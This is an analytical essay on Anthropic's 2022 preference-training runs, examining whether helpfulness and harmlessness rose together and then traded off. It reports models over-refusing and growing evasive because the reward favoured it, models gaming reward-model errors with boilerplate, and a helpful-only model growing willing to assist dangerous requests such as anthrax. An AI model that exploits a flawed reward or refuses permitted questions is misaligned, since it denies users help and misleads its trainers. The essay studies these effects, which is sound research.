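# Helpfulness and harmlessness in preference training: joint gains followed by a trade-off

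## What would it mean for helpfulness and harmlessness to reach a trade-off?

Preference training fine-tunes a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, on judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers use it after the model has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. They commonly train for helpfulness, which roughly means doing what the user asks and doing it well, and harmlessness, which roughly means not causing harm or assisting with it. These two qualities conflict on some requests. For example, giving a would-be bank robber a good plan is helpful to the robber but harmful to other people.

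A conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness on some requests doesn't determine what happens over a whole course of training. A model with no preference training usually answers questions poorly and does little to avoid writing harmful text, so it may be able to improve a good deal on both before gains in one start to limit the other. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published results from models with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in which both qualities seemed to improve at first and then diverge. The models may have reached a real limit on how far both could improve together, but other causes could produce the same pattern, and telling them apart requires looking closely at what the researchers trained and measured.

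### Preference training, step by step

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect preferences, and train a second model to predict those preferences. They then optimise the first model against the second model's scores. Anthropic's runs followed this method, and most of the detail below comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

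Preference training uses pairs of responses. A person writes a message, receives two replies and picks one, and the conversation continues from that reply. A conversation typically includes about four such choices. An AI model can choose between the replies instead. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) showed a language model the conversation, both replies and a written principle about harm, and used the probabilities it gave to options "A" and "B" as the label. They did this only for harmlessness and kept human judgements for helpfulness.

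These pairs train a preference model, also called a reward model, which takes in a conversation and returns a single number $r$. Only the gap between two numbers matters. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that A wins about 73% of the time.

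Reinforcement learning then puts the number to use. The language model writes a response, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Over many rounds the model's output moves away from where it began. KL divergence measures how far:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

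Here $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution over responses $y$ and $\pi_0$ is the starting model's. The quantity is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to text that the starting model would rarely produce. The preference model's scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes the full reward $r - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

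At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a reward point. They thought it might be completely unnecessary. A penalty this small is unlikely to have caused any turn in the scores.

During the run, the researchers save snapshots, which are copies of the model at successive points, and later ask people to compare them. This is slow and expensive because every comparison needs new human judgement, but it avoids using the preference model to grade a system that was trained to score highly on that same preference model.

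Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method, drops the separate preference model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Lambert treats preference training as one stage of what developers now do after the initial training on text, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### What Anthropic asked people to judge

The definitions come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely and efficiently, as long as the task isn't harmful. A harmless assistant avoids offensive and discriminatory language, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. Askell and colleagues expected the two aims to conflict whenever someone asks for help with a harmful activity,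 and thought the best behaviour would be some compromise between them.

Bai and colleagues used a looser standard for the 2022 training data, mostly letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They collected two separate datasets. For helpfulness, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, workers red-teamed the model by writing messages designed to make it misbehave, and chose the *more harmful* reply. Training then treated the other reply as the better one. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

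Choosing the worse reply let workers explore how badly a model could behave, but it also made each red-teaming conversation more harmful as it went on. The resulting data contain many examples of what to avoid but few of a good reply to someone well into a harmful line of questioning. Bai and colleagues came to think that this made it harder to train models that are both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers choose the better reply.

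The datasets also overlap more than their names suggest. The instructions for the helpfulness task told workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so the helpfulness labels already reflect some preference for harmlessness. The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

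A helpful-only run takes its reward from a preference model trained only on helpfulness judgements, and an HH run takes its reward from one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. When Bai and colleagues trained preference models on one kind of data and tested them on the other, the models did far worse than chance. This suggests that on red-teaming prompts, the reply that looks more helpful is often the one that workers marked as more harmful. Yet preference models trained on a mixture learned to predict both kinds of judgement, and larger models did so more easily. This is possible because the two datasets cover different conversations, so a preference model can apply one standard to a request for a recipe and another to a request for a weapon.

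Later results on training with a mixture of both goals are less encouraging. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on both goals do not consistently perform nearly as well as models trained on only one. It also suggests that the goals are not always opposed, since training on harmlessness alone beat training on helpfulness alone on some helpfulness tests that penalise answers that look useful but mislead.

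### What an Elo score measures

To compare snapshots, both of Anthropic's 2022 papers use Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. A worker chats with two models at once and picks a reply at each turn. The researchers then fit one number to each model so that the differences between numbers reproduce the observed win rates. If one model leads another by $\Delta$ points, the chance that people prefer its reply is

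$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 50 Elo points means winning 57% of the time, 100 points means 64%, and 200 points means 76%. One point of preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points, so researchers can compare the preference model's predictions with human judgments.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. The researchers chose where to put zero, so a harmlessness score of zero doesn't show whether the model is safe. A 50-point drop in harmlessness and a 50-point gain in helpfulness represent win-rate changes of the same size, but they aren't necessarily equally important.

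An Elo score also depends on who judges. When Askell and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the score rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. They attributed this to the contractors' limited training and incentive to finish quickly, and did not believe the two largest models were equally capable. A flat Elo curve can therefore mean that the model stopped improving or that the judges could no longer see the improvement.

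### Slack and the frontier

If we plot helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, each snapshot of a model is a point and a training run is a path. A change is a Pareto improvement if it raises at least one score and lowers neither. The frontier is the set of attainable points from which no Pareto improvement is possible. Slack is a model's distance from the frontier, and while there is slack, both scores can rise. Once the model reaches the frontier, raising one score requires lowering the other.

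In an invented example, a training run starts with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0, 0), reaches snapshot A at (120, 90), and later reaches snapshot B at (150, 60). People prefer A to the starting model about 67% of the time for helpfulness and 63% for harmlessness, so the first stretch is a Pareto improvement. B wins 54% of helpfulness comparisons against A but only 46% of harmlessness comparisons. A run would follow a path like this if it first had room to improve on both measures, then reached a frontier where gaining on one meant losing on the other.

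Now suppose that another team trains the same starting model and gets a snapshot C at (160, 100). C beats both A and B on both scores, which means that A was never on the frontier and that the slope from A to B lay entirely below it. If nobody could have produced C or anything like it, A and B may well lie on the frontier, and the slope between them gives the going rate of exchange. The first team's plot looks identical in the two cases. **A downward slope is an observation about the models that someone trained. A binding frontier is a claim about what else was attainable.**

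Which points are attainable, and therefore where the frontier lies, depends on the starting model, the data and the training method. For example, C might be out of reach with one dataset and easy to reach with another. When Bai and colleagues plotted harmlessness against helpfulness in *Constitutional AI*, they described "a rough outline of a pareto frontier for each model", not a single frontier shared by all models.

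*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) explains that a model must be on the frontier if it maximises a weighted sum of two scores, with both weights positive. If some attainable model were better on one score and no worse on the other, its weighted sum would be higher, so the first model would not be the maximum.

An HH run contains a sum of this kind, because its average reward is the average score on helpfulness prompts plus the average score on red-teaming prompts, each weighted by that type's share of the prompts. But the guarantee holds only at the maximum, and a run may stop well short of it. The guarantee also applies only to the preference model's scores, and the best attainable pair of scores need not be the best attainable pair according to human judges. It doesn't cover a helpful-only run, which gives harmlessness no weight and so could maximize its own objective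 while harmlessness could still be improved without reducing helpfulness.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to train models that act through software tools, where safety means not taking harmful actions. He trained for safety, for helpfulness and for both. The results fell along one line, on which helpfulness fell as safety rose, and that line accounts for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training for both goals at once just gave another point on the line. It is unclear whether the line is a limit on what the models could achieve, because the training data contained strategies that did well on both goals. Those strategies show that doing well on both was possible on at least some of the tasks, but this doesn't establish that a different training method would have taught the models to do so reliably.

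### Three readings of a turn

Suppose that a run's snapshots improve on both scores at first, but later improve on one only while getting worse on the other. One reading is that the run reached a frontier, where the model had made all the joint progress that its starting point, data and training method allowed, and any further help came with further harm. Bai and colleagues remark that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness. This could happen late in training because a model that becomes more willing to carry out requests will also carry out more of the dangerous ones, unless it gets better at recognising them.

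Alternatively, the reward may have stopped tracking response quality. A preference model predicts human judgement well on responses like those it was trained on and less well on others, while reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highly, including responses the preference model overrates. Over-optimisation means raising the reward past the point at which real quality stops improving. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues describe over-trained models that were too harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or that added the same soothing boilerplate to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts. Human judges could mark such a model down even if there was still plenty of room to improve both helpfulness and harmlessness, since the decline would come from an error in the reward that a better reward might avoid.

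The turn could also come from the grading, if the people who compare the snapshots apply a standard that the reward does not include. The obvious candidate is evasiveness, which means declining or deflecting without engaging or giving a reason. Bai and colleagues suspect that their older harmlessness data favoured evasive replies, so a preference model trained on those data would reward evasiveness. For the comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, they told graders to choose between equally harmless replies by preferring the one that was not evasive and explained the problem. A model that grew more evasive would then gain reward while losing Elo points, without becoming any more dangerous.

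## Which training run shows both scores rising and then parting?

The closest measured case is a pair of training runs, one helpful-only and one HH, that Anthropic published in *Constitutional AI* in December 2022. Both runs trained models with 52 billion parameters, and people compared snapshots from several points in each run, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In an earlier Anthropic paper that year, Bai and colleagues tracked human judgements of helpfulness during a helpful-only run and an HH run, but they relied on the preference model's own scores to track harmlessness during training.

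*Constitutional AI* is mainly about replacing human harmlessness labels with AI ones. Bai and colleagues needed a helpful-only model to draft answers and then criticise and revise them, and they trained the HH model on human feedback for comparison. Neither of these December runs was meant to find a turning point, so they probably provide less evidence about the sequence than an experiment designed to find one would have.

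### The design of the two runs

Both runs started from a pre-trained model with no preference training. The runs in the earlier paper started from a context-distilled model, which behaves roughly as the plain model would if example conversations with a good assistant came before every request. Bai and colleagues dropped context distillation because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more.

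The December runs started from a plain pre-trained model, which has more to learn about being an assistant, so some of their early gain may be improvement that the earlier runs had already made before their first snapshot. Anthropic had also improved its pre-trained models in the meantime. For both reasons, we can't directly compare the curves from the two papers.

The December runs used the same training settings as the earlier ones, including the very small KL penalty. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that discourages large changes to the model in any single update.

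Bai and colleagues used the same pool of prompts for all the reinforcement learning runs in the paper to keep the comparison controlled. People wrote some of the prompts, and a language model generated the rest from a few examples.

| Type of prompt | Written by people | Generated by a model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 42,496 | 631,477 | 673,973 |
| Helpfulness | 135,296 | 474,300 | 609,596 |

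Red-teaming prompts therefore make up about 53% of the pool. The two runs had the same starting point, prompts and settings, so the intended difference between them was the preference model that supplied the reward.

Crowdworkers tested the models in new conversations that resembled the training prompts but did not repeat them. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 snapshots, which include smaller models and runs trained on AI feedback as well as the two runs discussed here.

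### What happened to the two scores

Bai and colleagues plotted the results in two ways. They first plotted each Elo score in its own panel, against the number of text sequences the model had trained on.

The zero in these panels needs some explanation. Bai and colleagues set it at the score of a model called SL-CAI, which they made by fine-tuning the pre-trained model on revised, less harmful answers to red-teaming prompts, along with ordinary helpful answers. SL-CAI was the starting point for the AI-feedback runs. The two human-feedback runs started from the pre-trained model instead, which was both less helpful and less harmless than SL-CAI. **Their curves therefore start below zero in both panels.**

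The paper's main results give these curves as plots, without a table of Elo scores. But Bai and colleagues do describe how the models rank, and the ranking is enough to work out much of what happened. For helpfulness, the order from lowest to highest is

$$\text{pre-trained} < \text{SL-CAI} < \text{HH} < \text{helpful-only}$$

and for harmlessness it is

$$\text{pre-trained} < \text{SL-CAI} < \text{HH}, \qquad \text{helpful-only} < \text{SL-CAI}$$

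The HH run shows both scores rising and then parting, at least as far as human graders could see. It started from a model that ranked below SL-CAI on both helpfulness and harmlessness and produced one that ranked above SL-CAI on both, so both scores must have risen at some point. Bai and colleagues also report that the harmlessness Elo score declined over the later stages of training, so its rise came earlier.

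The helpful-only run is less clear. Harmlessness declined over its later stages too, but the ranking doesn't show what happened earlier, because it places both the pre-trained model and the helpful-only model below SL-CAI on harmlessness and doesn't order the two. A decline "over the later stages" suggests that the earlier stages were different, but harmlessness could have risen then or stayed level. A separate rating of how harmful the model's answers were got worse during this run and gives no sign of an early improvement. I would be wary of counting this run as a second example of both scores rising and then parting.

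The second plot leaves out training time and puts helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, so each run appears as a path. Bai and colleagues note that points further to the right come from later in training, so helpfulness kept rising from one plotted snapshot to the next. The HH run's path first goes up and to the right as both scores rise, then down and to the right as harmlessness falls while helpfulness keeps improving.

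Only the part of such a path from the peak in harmlessness onwards could lie on a Pareto frontier, because each earlier snapshot is worse on both scores than a later one from the same run. Even these later snapshots are only the best of those tested, and a different run could still beat them.

In the caption to this plot, Bai and colleagues write that the helpful-only and HH models "exhibit a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness". This could refer to either of two comparisons. The first is within a run, where later snapshots were more helpful but less harmless than those at peak harmlessness. Only this comparison shows joint gains ending during training. The second is between the runs, where the helpful-only model was more helpful but less harmless than the HH model. This comparison shows the effect of changing the reward, and it would hold even if harmlessness had never fallen during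 either run.

*Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the helpful-only model Elo scores of about 145 for helpfulness and −50 for harmlessness, and the HH model about 100 and 0. These figures are rounded and were apparently read from the paper's plots. If they are right, the differences are fairly modest, as people would prefer the helpful-only model about 56% of the time for helpfulness and the HH model about 57% of the time for harmlessness.

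The HH model's harmlessness score of 0 is a little odd. If zero marks SL-CAI's score, the two models are equal, but Bai and colleagues rank the HH model higher. The number may come from a plot with a different zero, or from a late snapshot, taken after the model had lost some of its earlier gain. Either way, we can't use it to measure how far harmlessness fell from its peak.

### Losing a quality that the reward left out

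Although harmlessness fell late in both runs, the two falls are evidence about different things.

In the helpful-only run, the reward counted harmlessness only to the extent that the helpfulness judgements favoured polite refusals. A quality that the reward leaves out can get worse at any time, even when both qualities could still improve together. If a delivery company pays its drivers only for the number of parcels they deliver, they may start to drive less safely. This wouldn't show that speed and safety could no longer improve together, since the company never tried to improve both.

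The reward may even have favored harmful replies. If the helpful-only run used the shared pool of prompts, as Bai and colleagues indicate, about half of its training prompts were red-teaming prompts, and a preference model trained only on helpfulness scored the replies. Such preference models do much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, so the more harmful answer would have earned more reward on many of these prompts.

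The helpful-only run shows how a model can lose harmlessness when developers optimise for something else. It provides little evidence about whether a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness would have had to lose it. Bai and colleagues think the helpful-only model became more willing to help with dangerous requests, as we'd expect from a reward for helpfulness alone.

### Losing a quality that the reward included

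The fall in the HH run is harder to explain, and more relevant to the question of a frontier, because its reward included harmlessness. Human judgements of harmlessness could still have gone down in two ways.

The first is that the model gave up some harmlessness reward to get more helpfulness reward. For example, suppose that over some stretch of training the average score on helpfulness prompts rises by 0.3 and the average score on red-teaming prompts falls by 0.2. If the run draws prompts in proportion to the pool, the change in the average reward is

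$$0.475 \times 0.3 - 0.525 \times 0.2 \approx +0.04$$

The total still goes up, so the training algorithm would favour this change over no change. Helpfulness would gain about 52 Elo points and harmlessness would lose about 35. We'd expect this kind of exchange at a binding frontier, though it could also happen short of one if the algorithm failed to find a change that improved both.

The second possibility is that the harmlessness reward kept rising while human graders liked the replies less, which can happen without a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues favour an explanation of this type, in which the HH model grew more evasive and the graders marked it down.

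Plotting the preference model's score on red-teaming prompts next to the human harmlessness Elo score would help to separate these possibilities. The first would look more likely if both scores fell together, and the second if the preference model's score rose while the Elo score fell. Bai and colleagues plotted the preference model's scores separately for helpfulness and red-teaming prompts in their earlier paper, but the main results of *Constitutional AI* don't include this breakdown for the HH run.

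Later descriptions of the work tend not to distinguish between the two runs. In a policy memo from April 2023, Anthropic attributed the trade-off in training on human feedback to crowdworkers often rewarding evasive answers to unethical requests. That could plausibly explain the HH run, but it can't explain why harmlessness fell in the helpful-only run, where the reward included no harmlessness judgements.

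### How precise are the curves?

Some of the 24 snapshots are of smaller models, so the paper's four 52-billion-parameter reinforcement learning runs average fewer than six snapshots each. With so few points, we can see roughly that harmlessness rose and later fell, but we can't tell exactly when it started falling or whether the change was sudden.

The Elo scores are also noisy. Bai and colleagues left the error bars out of the plot of one score against the other to make it easier to read. We can get a rough idea of their size from the number of comparisons. Each comparison involves two snapshots, so 8,135 harmlessness comparisons spread evenly over 24 snapshots would give each one about $n = 678$. For a snapshot that wins a share $p$ of its comparisons, the standard error of its Elo score is about

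$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

which comes to 13 points when $p$ is one half. The standard error of the difference between two snapshots is then about 19 points, and a 95% interval extends about 37 points either way. **A fall in harmlessness of 20 or 30 points between two snapshots could easily be noise.**

This calculation probably makes the interval too narrow, because it treats every comparison as independent when one worker makes several in the same conversation. If a conversation has four comparisons and they all carry the same information, the interval should be twice as wide. The real width should be somewhere between the calculated width and double that, unless some snapshots got many more comparisons than others.

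Looking for a peak can also mislead because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be a bit too high by luck, so the next score will often be lower even if the model hasn't changed. Luck is a less convincing explanation here because harmlessness declined in both runs, and because Bai and colleagues describe a decline over the later stages rather than a single low score. But the same pool of graders judged both runs, so any quirk in their grading would affect both.

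It's also unclear how far the result generalises. The paper has results for smaller models, but its curves over training are only for 52 billion parameters, from one helpful-only run and one HH run. Reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed, so repeating the HH run with a new seed and the same settings would be valuable. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) has a later plot of helpfulness against harmlessness that includes a 175-billion-parameter model, but that model learned harmlessness from AI feedback, so the plot doesn't repeat the HH run at a larger size.

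## Was the late fall in harmlessness a real loss?

Bai and colleagues tentatively suggest that harmlessness fell late in the helpful-only run because the model became more willing to help with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax, and late in the HH run because the model became more evasive.

If both explanations are right, only the helpful-only model became more dangerous. We can partly check this because Bai and colleagues also scored the models in a second way that doesn't penalise evasiveness.

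### How evasiveness could lower a harmlessness score

Bai and colleagues told the December graders to prefer the more transparent and thoughtful of two similarly harmless replies, but the HH preference model had been trained on older comparisons in which graders judged only harm. The run therefore probably rewarded evasive replies that the December graders penalised.

The effect on Elo scores could be large. Suppose that two snapshots never write anything harmful, but the earlier one evades 30% of red-teaming prompts and the later one evades 40%. If graders follow the instruction perfectly and split the remaining ties evenly, then

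$$P(\text{later wins}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{e_{\text{later}} - e_{\text{earlier}}}{2}$$

where $e$ is the share of evasive replies. The later snapshot wins 45% of comparisons, which is a drop of about 35 Elo points. If evasion rose from 30% to 60%, the drop would be about 108 points. Neither snapshot has written anything harmful in either case.

The same instruction could even make the harmlessness score rise and then fall. Early in training, the model often writes something harmful, so most comparisons depend on which reply is less harmful, and the model gains points by replacing harmful answers with evasive ones. Once most replies are harmless, more of the comparisons depend on the manner of the reply, and the model loses points if it becomes evasive where it used to be thoughtful. The score would then fall even if the model became less harmful throughout training.

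That shows the explanation could work, but Bai and colleagues only say they "suspect" it, and they report no count of evasive replies at successive snapshots. Their sample responses show that the HH model was often evasive. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, it replied that it could not respond. But it gave direct advice to someone whose husband hit them, including to call a domestic violence hotline. These samples don't show whether evasion increased during the run.

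Bai and colleagues also point out that the gap in harmlessness between the helpful-only and HH models was much smaller in December than in their April 2022 paper. They think this is because penalising evasiveness raises the helpful-only model's score and lowers the HH model's. That explanation is consistent with the smaller gap, but a change of graders may also have contributed. Anthropic had mostly hired workers through the online platforms Upwork and MTurk, but for the December comparisons it used workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company.

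The new instruction makes the decline in the helpful-only run more convincing. Training a model only for helpfulness does little to encourage evasive answers, so the instruction should have favoured this model, but its harmlessness score still fell.

### A score that doesn't penalise evasiveness

The second measure builds on Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which crowdworkers tried to make a model behave badly, then rated their own success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict this rating from the whole conversation and used its predictions as a harmfulness score. For each snapshot, they averaged the score over 256 responses to each of 64 red-teaming prompts held out of training.

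Someone who tries to get bomb-making instructions and receives only "I can't answer that" has failed, so an evasive reply should score close to 0. Ganguli and colleagues found that the models their workers rated hardest to attack tended to be "harmless by being evasive". A score based on these ratings should therefore show whether the HH model became more harmful or just more evasive.

On this score, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the HH model became progressively less harmful. Bai and colleagues describe one trend for each run, so each run's trend applies to both stages below.

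| Run | Stage | Harmlessness Elo score | Predicted harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Early | Unclear | Gets worse |
| Helpful-only | Late | Falls | Gets worse |
| HH | Early | Rises | Improves |
| HH | Late | Falls | Improves |

The two measures agree about the later part of the helpful-only run and about the HH model becoming less harmful at first. The second agreement matters because an early rise in Elo alone could have come from more polished replies. The measures differ on the later part of the HH run, where graders liked the model's replies less and less while its predicted harmfulness kept falling. We would expect this if the model was becoming more evasive.

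### How reliable is the second score?

Bai and colleagues caution that the absolute scores may not be well calibrated, because workers may have their own biases in using the 0–4 scale. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 conversations again, and found a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 between the reviewers and the original worker (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) or failure. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks, so a model trained on these ratings may partly learn the habits of a small group.

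If the workers rated everything half a point too high, every snapshot's score would shift by about the same amount and the trend would stay the same. A bias that depended on the style of the reply would matter more. For example, the scoring model might have learned that replies beginning with an apology are nearly always safe. A model that learned to apologise and then comply would then score too well.

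Automated harmfulness scores do make errors of this sort. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same responses from two of Meta's models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Under one type of attack, the HarmBench classifier rated 4.4% of Llama-2's responses and 1.9% of Llama-3's as harmful, while OpenAI's moderation classifier rated 3.5% and 7.7% as harmful. One of the researchers labelled the same responses by hand and found little difference between the models, with 4.2% harmful for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

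Only the OpenAI classifier's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of that gap came from the classifier flagging refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. So two measures of harm can give different results because one is wrong, even if everyone agrees on what harm is.

The fixed prompts are another limitation, because 64 hand-picked prompts cover only a small part of what people might ask. Averaging over 256 responses removes most of the randomness in individual replies but doesn't widen that coverage. The graders who produced the Elo scores wrote new messages and could respond to the model's replies. In principle, the late HH model could have handled the fixed prompts better while giving in more often to a persistent person.

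The way a model is tested can matter a lot. Earlier tests on fixed prompts had suggested that showing a model example conversations with a good assistant makes it much less toxic. Ganguli and colleagues found that the examples made no discernible difference when people attacked the models in live conversation.

But I doubt that this explains the HH result. Bai and colleagues report that their earlier HH assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. Persistent requests would probably be unlikely to make such a model comply.

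A cleaner test would be to show the same pairs of HH replies to two groups of graders and tell only one group to penalise evasiveness. If Bai and colleagues are right, the late decline should mostly disappear among the graders who weren't told to do so. The paper's Elo scores don't allow this test, because Bai and colleagues used the new instruction for all the comparisons behind them.

### Over-optimised harmlessness in the April paper

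Anthropic had seen something similar before. In the April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues report that early in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues came to believe they had over-optimised harmlessness while under-optimising helpfulness.

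The researchers' evidence came from a training run of a 52-billion-parameter model. They regularly tested the model on held-out helpfulness and red-teaming prompts and, for each type, compared the preference model's scores for its replies with the scores of replies in the preference data. The model's replies scored within the usual range for those data on helpfulness prompts, but reached the upper tail on red-teaming prompts.

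The preference data contained few replies with such high harmlessness scores, so the preference model had little data for learning which of them were better. Bai and colleagues expected this policy to be very difficult to red-team but not very helpful.

They think harmlessness got so far ahead because refusing is easy to learn. To score well on red-teaming prompts, a model probably only needs to recognise a harmful request and respond with something like "I can't answer that". Being helpful takes many more skills. And if a bare refusal already counts as the least harmful reply, the model can't learn a better one from more data of the same kind.

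Bai and colleagues wanted the model to be a "hostage negotiator" that would explain why a request was harmful, and perhaps even try to talk the person out of it. The data contained few examples of this behavior for a model to learn from, because workers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn.

An independent audit of the dataset supports this account. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, labelled about 4,200 of the conversations that the dataset treats as the more harmless of a pair:

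- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to perform, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question.
- 43.7% were still harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

The acceptable group includes plain refusals as well as explanations, so good explanations make up at most 11.8% of the sample. A preference model can learn from such data that a non-answer is better than a harmful answer, but it has far fewer examples from which to learn that a good explanation is better than a non-answer.

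There is also some evidence that the preference model favours evasive replies even without reinforcement learning. Ganguli and colleagues generated 16 replies at a time and used a preference model trained on Anthropic's red-teaming data to pick the two least harmful. They did not train the language model further, but the chosen replies still tended to be evasive. This was an informal impression, not a count, but it suggests that the problem lies at least partly in the preference model and its data.

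Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. With fewer red-teaming prompts, the model gets less of its reward from refusing, but its training still lacks examples of better refusals. To provide them, they planned to collect new data in which workers choose the best reply. This might need careful instructions, because some workers in early versions of the task got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour but pick the least harmful reply.

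It isn't clear how much the December HH run benefited from this fix. Its preference data came from the same period, and slightly more than half of its prompts were red-teaming prompts. The April results make it quite plausible that the December reward pushed the HH model towards refusal. But they come from a different run and rely on the preference model's scores rather than human comparisons, so they don't establish that this push caused the late fall in the HH model's Elo score.

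### What if an unexplained refusal is itself a fault?

We could accept all of this and still think the graders were right to mark the HH model down. If a harmless assistant should treat people well and also keep dangerous information from them, then a curt refusal can be a failure of harmlessness. Someone who asks an honest question about race and prisons and gets such a refusal learns nothing, and may reasonably feel accused. Under this broader definition, a model that refuses more often without explanation has become less harmless, and the fall in its score reflects a real loss.

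Evasiveness can also affect some people more than others. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part of the dataset than in the helpfulness part. When they trained smaller models on the dataset with DPO, exaggerated safety behaviour, which includes refusing harmless requests, differed across demographic groups. A model that avoids ordinary questions about particular groups arguably does them some harm, even if none of its replies is offensive.

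I think this is a good reason to care about evasiveness, but it doesn't show that the HH model became more dangerous. Bai and colleagues describe evasive replies as completely harmless, and object to them mainly for making the model less transparent and helpful. If the graders followed their instructions, any points the HH model lost for evasiveness came from comparisons where they saw little difference in harm.

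Scoring harm and the manner of refusal separately would avoid this confusion. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale for refusals. A score of 1 is a direct answer, 3 is a clear refusal with little explanation, and 5 is a refusal that scolds the user, blocks safe related requests or ends the conversation.

Even this scale involves a choice about what makes a refusal good. A reply that mostly refuses, cites policy and may over-explain its limits gets a 4, a worse score than a curt refusal gets. Anthropic's graders might well have preferred some of those replies to a curt refusal. But researchers could still apply a scale like this to successive HH snapshots to see whether evasiveness rose as the Elo score fell.

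On the evidence available, the HH model's early gain in harmlessness and the helpful-only model's late loss appear on both measures. The HH model's late loss appears only in the comparisons where graders could penalise an unexplained refusal. **Without that loss, neither run clearly shows helpfulness and harmlessness improving together and then parting.**

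## Do other training runs show the same sequence?

The late fall in harmlessness in Anthropic's HH run may have come from the grading, so it would help to know whether other training runs show the same rise and fall. Several teams have since trained models for both helpfulness and harmlessness and reported both scores. But the studies discussed here mostly compare finished models rather than snapshots of a single run.

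### Snapshots, sweeps and versions

Snapshots of a single run can show the sequence directly, because only the amount of training differs between them. If the helpfulness and harmlessness scores both rise across the snapshots and one later falls, the sequence has occurred, whatever caused it. Anthropic's December 2022 runs provide this kind of evidence.

In a sweep, researchers repeat the training with a different setting each time and plot each finished model as a point. The points may form a curve that rises and then turns, but the curve does not show how any one model changed during training. For example, a run with a strong KL penalty might end with moderate scores on both qualities, while a run with a weak penalty ends with high helpfulness and low harmlessness. The second model may have lost harmlessness from its first step and never been as harmless as the first.

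Successive versions of a model differ from stages of a single run. A new version often starts from the previous one, but developers may change the data, the reward and the settings in between. If each version beats the last on both scores, joint gains were clearly possible. But the versions could improve steadily even if every run would have reached a trade-off had it continued, because a team could stop each run at its peak, collect better data and start again.

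So only snapshots can show the sequence itself. Sweeps and versions can still show whether joint gains and trade-offs occur in other models, and sometimes whether an apparent trade-off was avoidable.

### Varying the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the closest substitute for training time among the settings researchers might vary, because a weaker penalty lets the model move further from where it started. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested a range of penalties on PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model that could already follow instructions. Their starting point was a version they had fine-tuned on the preferred replies in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

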